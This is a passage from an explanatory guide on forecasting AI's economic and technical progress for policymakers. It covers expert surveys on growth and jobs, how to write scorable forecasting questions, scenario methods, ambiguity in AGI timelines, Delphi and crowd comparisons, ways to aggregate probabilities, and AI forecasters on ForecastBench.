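Finance ministries also need to know how AI progress would affect growth and jobs. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups to forecast these effects between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Ezra Karger, one of the two lead authors, is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, which published the paper without endorsing its views.

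The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The team had invited 4,866 experts, but only about 3% completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who completed it were younger, more European and less cited than those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for experience and location had little effect on the results. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a shorter summary from the Forecasting Research Institute, calls the sample "leading economists", which is generous, since only two came from the group of Nobel laureates and other famous names.

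Participants forecast what they actually expected for the US economy, and what they would expect if AI progress up to 2030 were slow, moderate or rapid. The table shows their actual expectations and their forecasts for rapid progress. It combines the two groups of AI experts, as the researchers do. Labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was about 62% in early 2026.

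| Group | Annual growth, 2025–29 | Annual growth, 2045–49 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | Participation in 2050 | The same, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60% | 57.7% |

Karger and colleagues summarise the growth forecast under rapid AI progress as "around 4%", but the economists' median is 3.5%. Even 3.5% growth would make the American economy about 25% larger in 2050 than it would be under the economists' main forecast.

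The main forecast of 2.5% is higher than most official ones, although it looks cautious. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect about 2.0% over the next few years and 1.7% in the long run. A treasury that adopted the economists' figure would expect noticeably more tax revenue than under its usual models.

The economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average. They gave moderate progress 47%, so most of them expected AI to become much more capable by 2030 without changing growth much. In their written explanations, they noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

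The economists expected labour force participation to fall by 7 percentage points, from 62% to 55%, if AI progressed rapidly. They still expected a fall of 2.8 points under slow progress, mainly because the population is ageing. The researchers attribute the other 4.2 points to AI. That is 11 million of the roughly 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, which they round down to 10 million lost jobs. They describe AI's share of the decline as "roughly half", though 4.2 out of 7 is 60%. They also acknowledge that a world with rapid progress might differ from one with slow progress in other ways.

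The economists were very unsure about the rapid scenario. Their typical 80% range for annual growth in the late 2040s ran from 1% to 7%, and for participation in 2050 from 45.5% to 61%. At 45.5% participation, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce. A government that planned only for 55% participation would be unprepared for this outcome, which economists consider quite possible.

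Officials can also get different expert forecasts depending on which of the institute's studies they consult. For 2030, the economists expected AI to assist with 10.1% of US work hours, while the LEAP experts expected 18%. The economists expected AI to use 4% of electricity, and the LEAP experts 7%. The two studies surveyed different people and gave them different starting figures for work hours.

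Karger and colleagues then looked at why economists disagree. One theory is that they differ mainly over how capable AI will become. To test it, the researchers fitted a probability distribution to each economist's forecasts and split the total variance, a measure of spread, into four parts. These are the results for growth in 2025–29:

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
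| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Nearly all the disagreement between economists was therefore about AI's effects. The middle half of the economists gave rapid progress a chance between about 7% and 20%, a 13-point gap. But they expected rapid progress to raise growth by only about 0.8 percentage points in this period, from 2.5% to 3.3%, so moving from one end of that range to the other changes expected growth by about 0.1 points (0.13 × 0.8). Disagreement about capabilities would matter much more among people who thought rapid progress would double the growth rate.

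The method probably overstates somewhat how much of the disagreement is about the economy. The researchers had to treat slow and moderate progress as one scenario because they had not collected full ranges for each. The scenarios also combine software with robotics, so two economists who both assume "rapid" progress may be picturing different technology. The calculation would count any resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues doubt that this happened often, because the written explanations described broadly similar technology. Even with some error, a finance ministry would probably learn more from evidence on how quickly firms adopt AI than from another forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability.

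The survey also covered six policies. Economists expected support for retraining to raise participation in 2030 by half a percentage point, or by a full point under rapid progress, and 71.8% wanted the government to adopt it. They expected a universal basic income of $1,000 a month to lower participation by two points. Economists and the public differed most over a guaranteed government job for anyone who wants one, which 57.1% of the public supported but only 13.7% of economists. The public's forecasts for growth and participation were fairly similar to the economists', so better forecasts might do little to resolve that disagreement.

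## Turning a policy question into questions that can be scored

The Forecasting Research Institute chooses its own questions, so a ministry that wants forecasts about its own decisions has to write some itself. Ministers tend to ask questions like "Should we prepare for very powerful AI?", which no panel can answer with a probability that anyone could check later. A question that can be scored needs a date, a measure and a source that will report the result.

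In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) held a meeting with members of Congress Bill Foster and Ted Lieu to discuss which warning signs might show that AI was becoming more general and autonomous. A warning sign is useful only if people agree beforehand what would count as seeing it.

### From a decision to a question

Officials can start by naming the decision. Suppose a science ministry must decide in November 2027 whether to pay for a team that inspects how AI companies use AI in their own research. The minister asks, "Should we plan for AI doing most AI research by 2029?" Her officials work out that the team is worth its cost if the chance of this exceeds 20%, and they currently think it is 30%.

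Next they list what would change their minds. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes a procedure for doing this, which Cultivate Labs adapted from techniques used in US intelligence. Staff start with the broad issue, break it into "drivers" that directly influence it, and then list "signals" under each driver, which are events or figures that show where the driver is heading. In the ministry's case, one driver is what AI can do, and one of its signals is the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. Staff turn each signal into one or more forecasting questions, then combine the forecasts into a summary, dashboard or index for senior people who won't read every question.

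Most issues have more signals than a panel has time to forecast, so officials must choose. A signal is worth forecasting if seeing it, or failing to see it, could change the decision. Suppose one signal has a 90% chance of appearing if AI is going to do most AI research by the deadline, and a 40% chance if it isn't. If the signal appears, the ministry's 30% estimate should rise to 49%. If it doesn't, the estimate should fall to about 7% (0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and 0.03 is 7% of their total). That is below the 20% threshold, so the ministry would drop the plan.

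A second signal has a 60% chance of appearing in the first case and a 50% chance in the second. The ministry's estimate would be 34% if the signal appeared and 26% if it didn't. The ministry would hire the inspectors either way, so even a perfect forecast of this signal wouldn't help the minister decide.

The resolution criteria then have to cover awkward cases, such as a system that a company has built but not released, or a source that later revises its figures. Officials should check whether the criteria could be met without the outcome they care about, or whether that outcome could occur without meeting them. The RAND platform's 2025 question about export controls had a gap of this kind because it made an exception for controls aimed at a single country.

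*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to write questions and other AI agents to check them. One agent assesses whether better research and judgment would improve the forecast, another looks for ambiguity, and a third checks whether anyone could find the answer. A fourth makes a quick forecast to catch questions whose answer is already obvious. Only about one in nine drafts (1,499 of 14,073) remained after the checks and the removal of duplicates. A ministry could make the same checks by hand, and should expect to discard many drafts.

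### CSET's scenario method

CSET built its three Foretell scenarios, all set in 2025, by combining two uncertainties: whether US–China tensions would rise or fall, and whether the AI industry would boom or decline. Of the four possible combinations, the team left out falling tensions with a declining industry because experts thought it was unlikely.

Page and colleagues then chose "predictors" for each scenario and figures to measure each predictor. They measured US–China tension by trade, visas for highly accomplished Chinese workers, American public opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. For each figure, they extended the historical trend and asked the crowd for a forecast. They called the gap between the two the "trend departure" and divided it by the width of the trend's 95% confidence interval to compare figures that normally vary by different amounts.

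For example, the crowd expected US–China trade of $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the trend. The confidence interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure was 142 ÷ 156, or about 0.9. The departures for the other three measures of tension were 1.1, 0.5 and 0, and the plain average of all four was 0.6. If trade had counted for half of the total and airspace incursions for a tenth, the weighted average would have been 0.8.

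The team concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely. But the largest departure by far, 5.2, was for remote software jobs, presumably because of the pandemic, and it pointed towards the scenario in which tensions fall. If the team had averaged the departures for each scenario, counting those that pointed away from it as negative, the falling-tensions scenario would have scored highest, at about 0.9, and the other two would have scored 0.3 and −0.9. Page and colleagues decided against this second round of averaging because they had too few measures and it would have magnified errors in how they chose and weighted them. That was sensible, but their conclusion therefore depended on their judgment about which departures mattered as well as on the crowd's forecasts.

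CSET checked 16 of these questions after they closed. The early results suggested the crowd might be good at predicting when a figure would depart from its trend, though 16 questions are too few to establish much. CSET also tried using crowd forecasts in a debate among experts and policymakers about the Pentagon's relationship with Silicon Valley.

The method works best for things with a long statistical record, such as trade. It's harder to apply to the arrival of the first AI system that can run a research project alone, because there is no trend to depart from.

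### Integrated strategic forecasting

RAND and Metaculus developed a later version, integrated strategic forecasting, which can also use one-off events. It has five steps:

1. The team agrees on the issue, the deadline and who will use the results.
2. It writes scenarios, breaks them into drivers and signals, and turns the signals into questions. It keeps the questions whose answers would be most informative.
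3. It arranges the questions on a map that links each one to its signal and driver.
4. As forecasts change, it feeds the probabilities and the forecasters' reasons back into the scenarios, and reconsiders the scenarios if a result contradicts one of their assumptions.
5. It briefs policymakers at a point in their planning cycle when they can use the results, then starts again.

The fourth step is the main advance on ordinary scenario planning because it helps officials tell which scenario is becoming more likely. They have no agreed way to do this with GO-Science's scenarios, for instance. A map could show them that three signals of rapid progress had appeared and that the crowd now expected a fourth.

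The map doesn't show how much each signal should count. Two signals may also measure nearly the same thing, such as two coding tests that improve together, and a team that treats them as separate evidence will become too confident. The method is exploratory, and the RAND programme behind it has since closed.

### Why "When will AGI arrive?" is hard to use

Many officials would rather ask directly when artificial general intelligence will arrive. The answer depends heavily on how the term is defined. The table shows two live Metaculus questions (as of late July 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, and two questions from a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

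| Question | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general AI", Metaculus | One system passes a basic Turing test, a language puzzle test and a college entrance exam, and masters an old Atari game | September 2027 |
| "General AI", Metaculus | One system passes a tougher two-hour Turing test and several other tests, including robotics | November 2030 |
| "High-level machine intelligence", 2023 survey | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
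| AGI, LEAP experts | An affordable system outperforms 90% of professionals in nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| "Full automation of labour", 2023 survey | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 |

In a Turing test, judges try to tell from a conversation whether they are talking to a machine. Different people answered these questions at different times, so definitions don't explain every gap. But the medians for the two questions from the same survey are 69 years apart. If machines outperform people at every task, they should be able to do every occupation soon afterwards, so much of that gap probably comes from the wording.

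Even precise criteria can fail to measure what policymakers need to know. According to The Decoder, weakly general AI requires one system to have all four specified skills, including the ability to explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick argued that AI had met every condition except the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But he credited the three successes to three different models. The forecast may therefore depend largely on when someone chooses to demonstrate all four skills in one system, which is of little interest to a finance ministry.

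Forecast dates also move when a question's wording stays the same. Metaculus' median date for weakly general AI once moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. January 2026 passed, and by June the median was June 2028. By late July, the median date was nearly ten months earlier. The forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 in February 2025, about 2033 in early 2026 and November 2030 in July 2026.

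A site's choice of average matters too. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the criteria for general AI but displays an expected (mean) date of 2036. A few very late guesses can pull a mean well past the median. If four forecasters say 2028, 2030, 2032 and 2060, their median is 2031 and their mean is halfway through 2037.

RAND's review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, March 2026), found problems with every method. Expert surveys are sensitive to wording, and no expert has a record of predicting AGI. Crowd platforms have done well on short-term questions, but they need narrow criteria, which probably makes their predicted dates too early for broader definitions of AGI. Some models estimate when developers will have enough computing power to match the human brain, but estimates of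 the brain's power differ by orders of magnitude. In 2020, one influential model gave a median of about 2050, and an update with newer data gives about 2030. Extending past trends can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

Sarma and colleagues therefore rate specific dates as a weak signal. They have much more confidence in the general shift towards earlier dates, and in data on computing power and investment. Language models drafted most of the review, and human researchers directed and checked the work. The review has the same problem with definitions that it describes, since it defines high-level machine intelligence in one place as machines that beat people at every task, and in another as machines that can do most jobs as well as a typical person.

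Its most useful idea for officials is to separate three stages: when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it changes the economy or national security. A security agency may need to act at the first stage, because a system that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before it goes on sale. A labour ministry can watch employment and wages, but would have to prepare retraining programmes in advance.

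These differences affect the advice that officials receive. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants had to respond to an imagined AGI breakthrough. It reports that people who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting lead wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures.

### Will AI do most AI research by 2029?

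The minister's question also needs definitions. "By 2029" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. "Most" could refer to tasks, hours or important discoveries, and "doing" research could include helping a person with it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments rethink their plans if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research, but this threshold wouldn't work as a forecasting question either, because they don't specify how to measure the percentage.

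If the ministry chooses 31 December 2028 as its deadline, it could ask a panel five questions, starting with two about what AI can do.

> **Question 1.** Will METR estimate by 30 September 2027 that an AI system can complete software tasks that take a human expert at least 160 hours, with a 50% success rate? METR's central estimate counts, whatever its margin of error. Unreleased systems count. If METR gives only a lower limit, that limit must be at least 160 hours. If METR has published no such estimate by the deadline and no new estimates at all since 1 April 2027, the question is void.

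This is four working weeks, in line with another of RAND's suggested triggers, AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks. The question resolves before the minister decides, but it covers only software and requires only a 50% success rate. METR's tasks also have clear goals, whereas a researcher has to decide which problems are worth working on.

> **Question 2.** Will an independent organisation report by 30 September 2027 that an AI agent matched or beat the median human expert on most of a set of AI research tasks, with 40 hours for each task? The test must include at least five tasks, and at least four experts must attempt each one. The agent must cost no more to run than an expert's pay for the same work. No AI developer may own or fund the organisation. If nobody publishes such a test, the question is void.

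The time limit matters because, in a 2024 study that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI agents beat experts at short research tasks but the experts gained more from extra time. The cost limit prevents a developer from winning by running thousands of copies. The test would take at least 800 hours of expert time (5 × 4 × 40), so the ministry might have to pay for it. The test leaves out experiments that need an AI company's computing power, and a good result wouldn't show that companies trust AI to do the work.

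> **Question 3.** In a ministry survey in November 2028, will the median respondent report that AI systems usually complete more than half of 40 listed research tasks without a person doing the main work? The ministry will publish the list in 2027. The question is void unless at least 100 research staff respond, including at least ten from each of three of these companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

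This question is about the use of AI. Because the list of tasks is fixed, people can't decide that a task was never research once AI can do it. However, the list gives minor and major tasks equal weight and leaves out new kinds of work that appear after 2027. Staff may also exaggerate, or their employers may forbid them to answer. The companies' internal productivity figures and records of code changes are better evidence, but the companies keep them private.

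> **Question 4.** Will Epoch AI estimate by 30 June 2029 that the doubling time for algorithmic efficiency in 2028 was at most one third of the doubling time in 2025? Both estimates must use the same method. If Epoch AI doesn't publish them, the question is void.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing. A first draft of the question might have asked whether it improved "three times as fast". If efficiency had tripled in 2025, one reader would take the phrase to mean a ninefold gain in 2028 and another a 27-fold gain. Asking about the doubling time makes it clear that 27-fold is meant. The question leaves out the possibility that AI does most of the research but progress doesn't speed up, perhaps because new ideas have become harder to find. Companies may also keep their best techniques secret.

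> **Question 5.** Will at least five of seven named experts judge by 31 January 2029 that, in the last three months of 2028, AI systems designed, ran and interpreted more than half of the research projects at at least one company in Question 3? Projects count even if people approved the plans and results. The ministry will name the experts and two substitutes before forecasting begins, and exclude anyone who works for or receives money from an AI developer. If fewer than seven vote, the question is void.

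This question is the closest to what the minister asked, but the experts may not see confidential evidence, and forecasters have to predict the experts' judgment as well as the facts. Forecasters give the probability of a yes-or-no result, which avoids the confusion over the 23% in LEAP's first report.

The last three questions resolve after the minister's decision, so she would have only forecasts for those. Suppose the panel's answers to the five questions, in order, are 80%, 55%, 25%, 15% and 20%. The pattern suggests that the panel expects AI to become capable of much of the work before companies hand most of it over, though the average, 39%, has no useful meaning. The ministry might then hire a few inspectors and ask the panel again in six months. It would need separate, conditional forecasts to estimate whether inspectors would reduce any danger.

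### How questions fail

AI can reach the top of a test long before a forecasting question about that test closes. MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, was meant to be hard for years. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the roughly 90% that human experts get. Later models bunched together in the high 80s, where a higher score is weak evidence that a model is better. RAND's list of indicators to watch had a similar problem by the time it appeared, because it describes AI as well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while an earlier chapter of the same review reports a score of about 85%. Measures with no maximum score, such as task length, last longer, although the people who run them must keep finding harder tasks.

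Sources can also fail. Bosse and colleagues asked a forecaster to settle 100 of their questions by hand, and three couldn't be settled because the data were missing. A US government shutdown had interrupted data collection for one, and the named sources for the other two didn't publish the figures needed. Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions. In March 2025 it also resolved its 2021 question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* as "ambiguous", probably because the contest had stopped running. The question about weakly general AI refers to the same prize. Officials can reduce this risk by naming a backup source and a person who will decide if both sources fail.

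A question can also resolve without any problems and still be useless. When Bosse and colleagues had expert forecasters review a sample of their questions, the reviewers rated 16.8% as answerable but trivial or uninteresting. An official would probably reject many more. In mid-2026 Metaculus was asking what the highest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a ranking of AI models, would be on 31 August. That question has a date, a measure and a source, but a few points' difference in the score probably wouldn't change any minister's decisions. Before sending a question to a panel, staff can ask the official what she would do if the forecast were 10% and what she would do if it were 90%. If she would do the same thing in both cases, they should ask the panel something else.

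## Choosing the forecasters and combining their answers

The ministry has written its five questions about AI research and now has to decide who should answer them. People who work in AI laboratories know the subject, but few have ever had a forecast scored. Superforecasters have long track records, mostly on elections, wars and prices. Since mid-2026 the ministry has also had to consider AI systems, because the best now forecast about as well as superforecasters on one leading test.

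### What each kind of forecaster is good for

| Source | Best use | Cost to a ministry | Can an official cite it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject experts | Technical questions, and deciding which evidence matters | Fees, and weeks of arranging diaries | Easily, by name and post, though few have a record |
| Superforecasters | Questions that settle within a year or two | A supplier's fee | Yes, if their scores come with the forecast |
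| Open crowd | Watching many questions for months | Software and several staff | Yes, but readers will ask who took part |
| Prediction market | Prominent events in the near future | Nothing, if the market already exists | Awkwardly, because it looks like betting |
| AI systems | Hundreds of questions, or answers within the hour | Computing, and staff to check the work | As supporting evidence |

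The ministry's question about METR's task lengths suits superforecasters. The answer will be known within months, past figures are available, and the main skill is judging how much the trend might change. The question about what research staff will say in a survey is harder for outsiders, since much of the evidence is inside the companies. The ministry should include staff from several companies on that panel, because each company may have a stake in the answer.

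An open crowd costs little per forecast, but sometimes only a few members answer a given question, as happened on INFER. Platforms with open crowds usually average the answers, either equally or weighted by each forecaster's past performance, as *Modernizing Defense Through Crowdsourcing* explains.

Real-money markets give traders a strong reason to be right, but they work badly for distant events. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 60% chance that a contract will pay $1 in nine years, and she could earn 4% a year elsewhere. The contract is worth 42 cents to her today (0.60 ÷ 1.04⁹), and the opposite contract, which pays if the event doesn't happen, is worth 28 cents. She has no reason to trade while the price of "yes" is between 42 and 72 cents, so an official can't infer her 60% estimate from the price. Some markets pay interest on deposits, which narrows the gap. In a market on what a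 minister will do, people who know the minister's plans can also trade on them, so an official who quotes the price may be repeating information leaked from her own department.

A forecasting record is better evidence of accuracy than an expert's job title, but it is harder to cite. Everyone understands what a professor of computer science is, while a forecasting record needs a sentence of explanation, such as "these 15 people's last 60 forecasts on AI had an average Brier score of 0.14".

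The ministry can also give experts and forecasters different jobs. In its project on the Pentagon and Silicon Valley, CSET compared experts who expected the relationship to improve with those who didn't, looked for the developments on which the two groups disagreed, and put questions to the crowd of forecasters. It hoped this would focus the debate and leave a record of what everyone had expected. That seems a better use of a ministry's scarce experts than asking each of them for 50 probabilities.

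### The Delphi method in practice

Officials who want probabilities from experts often use the Delphi method, which RAND developed. The experts usually answer in two or three rounds, and a facilitator removes the names before sharing the group's answers, so a junior researcher can disagree with a famous one without embarrassment.

RAND's own staff disagreed early on about whether the Delphi method worked. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, wrote that six experiments had indicated it might be useful in military, educational and business planning. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, argued that nobody should use it until experiments had established its principles. The method is hard to judge partly because Delphi groups tend to converge, and convergence can be mistaken for accuracy. If five experts start at 10, 20, 30, 60 and 80% and finish between 25 and 40%, they may have learned from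 each other or just moved towards the middle. An organiser who keeps the first-round answers can later score both the first and final answers to see which were more accurate.

### RAND's comparison on Chinese lithography

RAND has since put the same problem to a Delphi group and a crowd. Ying Yi Dang's chip-tool project at RAND examined how soon Chinese firms could build their own lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Export controls keep the most advanced ones out of China. In October 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked its crowd two questions. *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) covered the older kind, and *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) covered the kind that prints the finest patterns.

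| What a Chinese organisation must produce | Deadline | Crowd's final forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machines that process at least 140 wafers an hour | Before 1 January 2026 | 37% | Almost certainly did not happen |
| EUV machines that process at least 90 wafers an hour | Before 1 January 2030 | 45% | Still open |

Both speeds were about half those of the latest machines from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market. The crowd could forecast only until 30 November 2024. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *China's Lithography Leap* explains that staff chose not to score the answers because the people who wanted them were interested in a longer period. That removed one reason for forecasters to take care. The Initiative also recorded a crowd forecast of only 25% for the DUV question in early November, so the crowd moved 12 points in the wrong direction in under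 four weeks.

RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (May 2026) compared the crowd with a Delphi workshop of experts. According to ThinkTankWeekly's 2026 summary of the same title, the two groups identified similar influences, but the Delphi group was slightly more accurate and put more emphasis on how little time China had. The summary doesn't give the group sizes or the experts' probabilities.

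The experts' caution about the early deadline looks right. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* describes a July 2026 report that China had begun producing immersion DUV machines in low volumes, with about five planned for that year. The report came nearly seven months after the deadline.

However, a single settled question is very weak evidence about which method is better. If a Chinese firm had finished its machine eight months earlier, the crowd would have had the better score. Suppose the experts had put the chance of the event at 25% and the crowd had put it at 37%. The chance of it not happening would be 75% if the experts were right and 63% if the crowd was. Someone who began with no opinion about which group was right should therefore be only 54% confident in the experts after the event didn't happen (0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.63)).

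We can also estimate how many questions a fair contest needs. If one group always gives the true probability p and the other is always wrong by g, their Brier scores differ by g² on average. Luck makes the difference vary from question to question, with a standard deviation of 2g√(p(1 − p)). For the average difference to be twice its standard error, the groups must answer about 16p(1 − p) ÷ g² questions. With p = 0.25 and g = 0.12, that is about 208. Only two questions will have settled once the EUV question does, and they aren't independent, because a Chinese breakthrough in optics would make both machines more likely.

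The EUV forecast of 45% already looks high. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* used ASML's history as a guide, matching China's 2025 EUV prototype to machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began commercial production of its 5-nanometre chips with ASML's EUV machines in 2020, 12 to 14 years later. The same gap would put China at that stage between 2037 and 2039. The same approach gives 2033 to 2036 for immersion DUV machines that can make 7-nanometre chips.

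These dates are for large-scale commercial use, a stricter test than RAND's, and China can copy methods that ASML had to invent. Still, a lithography specialist can bring this kind of comparison to a panel. A good generalist would know to look for a comparable past case but might not know that 12 years passed between ASML's demonstration machines and TSMC's 5-nanometre chips.

### A workshop with eleven people

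A ministry can bring professional forecasters and subject experts together without a standing platform. Anderson-Samways and Delaney, in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (2025), describe a workshop for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They invited six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, and used a procedure called IDEA, for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". Participants study the question and make a private estimate, discuss their reasons, and then privately estimate again. The organiser averages the final answers.

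The participants considered who would build the first "AIR-10" system, the report's label for a very advanced level of AI. They assumed it would appear in the United States by 2035. The organisers gave them data on whether governments or private companies had led comparable projects, including the computer, the atomic bomb and earlier advances in AI.

On average, they gave a 34% chance that a project led by the US government would build and acquire the system. The most likely form was a consortium, at 14%, followed by a single private contractor, at 9%. They gave 4% each to a government lab and a nationalised company, and 3% to legally compelling a private company. They gave a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control such a project if there were one. Multiplying the two averages gives roughly a 16% chance of a project under military or intelligence control.

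The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%, but the groups are too small to show that the two professions differ. If answers within each group had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the gap would be 20 × √(1/6 + 1/5), or about 12 points, which is about as large as the gap itself. Individual participants were also very unsure, with 90% ranges that ran from 11% to 61% on average.

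The design's great advantage is its low cost. If a ministry copied it and paid 11 people £800 a day for two days, it would spend £17,600 on their time, well below the £50,000 limit for direct purchases under Britain's futures framework. The answer won't settle whether the true figure is 28% or 40%. But an official who had assumed that a government takeover was nearly certain, or nearly impossible, would learn that neither group shared that view.

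### Five answers, four results

Averaging is one way to combine a panel's answers. Suppose five people give 10, 20, 30, 60 and 80%. For some other methods, the ministry first converts each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), which gives 1/9, 1/4, 3/7, 3/2 and 4. The product of these odds is 1/14, and their geometric mean is the fifth root of that, about 0.59. The ministry converts odds o back into a probability using o ÷ (1 + o).

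| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (10 + 20 + 30 + 60 + 80) ÷ 5 | 40% |
| Median | The middle answer | 30% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.59 ÷ 1.59 | 37% |
| The same, extremised by squaring the odds | 0.35 ÷ 1.35 | 26% |

If a programme is worth its cost only when the risk is above 35%, it qualifies under the mean and the geometric mean but not under the other two methods. An official who sees all four results before choosing a method can pick one that supports the decision she already wanted. The ministry should therefore choose its method before anyone forecasts, and publish it.

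The mean makes sense if the ministry thinks one of the five is probably right but has no idea which. The mean forecast's Brier score is also never worse than the average of the individual scores, because it always equals that average minus the variance of the answers. In this example the variance is 0.068. If the event happens, the five people average 0.428 and their mean forecast scores 0.360. If it doesn't, they average 0.228 and the mean scores 0.160. The mean can still easily do worse than the best forecaster on the panel.

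The median is safer when somebody might have misread the question or be trying to skew the result. If the person at 80% changes her answer to 99%, the median stays at 30%. But it also stays there if she changed her answer because she learned something important.

The geometric mean of odds is more consistent when new evidence arrives. If a test result should double everyone's odds, the five answers rise to about 18, 33, 46, 75 and 89%, and their geometric mean of odds gives 54%. Doubling the odds of the old combined forecast also gives 54%. With the ordinary mean, combining the new answers gives 52%, but doubling the odds of the old mean gives 57%.

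The geometric mean is also very sensitive to answers near 0% or 100%. If the person at 10% had said 0.1%, the geometric mean would fall from 37% to 19%, while the mean would fall only from 40% to 38%. A single answer of 0% would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other four people said. The geometric mean is therefore a poor choice for questions about AI catastrophes, where people struggle to tell one tiny probability from another, unless the organiser sets a minimum answer in advance.

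Weighting by record means giving more weight to the answers of forecasters with better records. If the two forecasters with the highest answers have the best records and count double, the mean rises to 49%, but it falls to 32.5% if the three with the lowest answers count double instead. Weighting is defensible when everyone has answered dozens of similar questions that have settled. With only five or ten settled questions, the weights would mostly reflect luck, so equal weights are better at the start.

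### When to push a forecast away from 50%

Extremising helped the Good Judgment Project win its tournament, and a simple model shows why it can work. Suppose all five people start at 50% and then each finds a separate piece of evidence. Someone with all five pieces should multiply the five odds, which gives odds of 1/14, or a probability of about 7%. This is the same as raising the geometric mean of the odds to the fifth power. If the five had all read the same articles instead, there would be no extra evidence to count, so the correct power would be one and the forecast would stay at 37%.

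Squaring the odds is a compromise between these cases. A panel needs less extremising when its members have talked at length, or have all studied the same briefing, as in the IAPS workshop, than when they worked alone.

The calculation also assumes that 50% is the right starting probability. Suppose instead that events like this one normally happen 10% of the time, and that all five people started from that figure. The starting odds were then 1/9. The panel's odds of 0.59 are about 5.3 times as high, so on balance their evidence favours the event. If the ministry squares the 5.3 instead of the 0.59, the odds become 28 × 1/9, or about 3.1, which gives a forecast of 76% instead of 26%.

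For questions about coups or elections, an agency can look up how often such events happen, and can use hundreds of settled questions to tune how far it extremises the combined forecast, meaning how far it moves the forecast away from that base rate. Nobody knows what base rate to use for the first AI system that can run a research project alone. A ministry with a new panel should use the mean or median, and wait to extremise until it has enough results to test whether doing so helps.

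Whichever formula the ministry uses, it should also report the individual answers. If all five forecasters in the example had said 40%, the mean would be the same, but a minister who saw their answers would know that they agreed. The gap between 30% and 60% might come from something the ministry can check, such as whether the forecasters counted unreleased systems. With a larger panel, the ministry could give the middle answer and the range that contains half of the answers in one line of a briefing.

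### How good AI forecasters are

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench has tested hundreds of AI forecasters on two kinds of question. Software generates "dataset" questions from sources such as share prices and records of armed conflict. "Market" questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, including Metaculus and Polymarket. Epoch AI points out that the systems can't have memorised the answers in training, because the outcomes are unknown when they make their forecasts.

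In April 2026 superforecasters still led AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026). In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that this lead had largely disappeared. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. On dataset questions alone, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. Five months earlier, the median superforecaster had expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench in 2028.

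Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and sets the final probability.

"Parity" here means that the difference in accuracy between the AI systems and the superforecasters is not statistically significant. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, so if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the superforecasters 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are compatible with equal skill, but also with a small remaining human lead.

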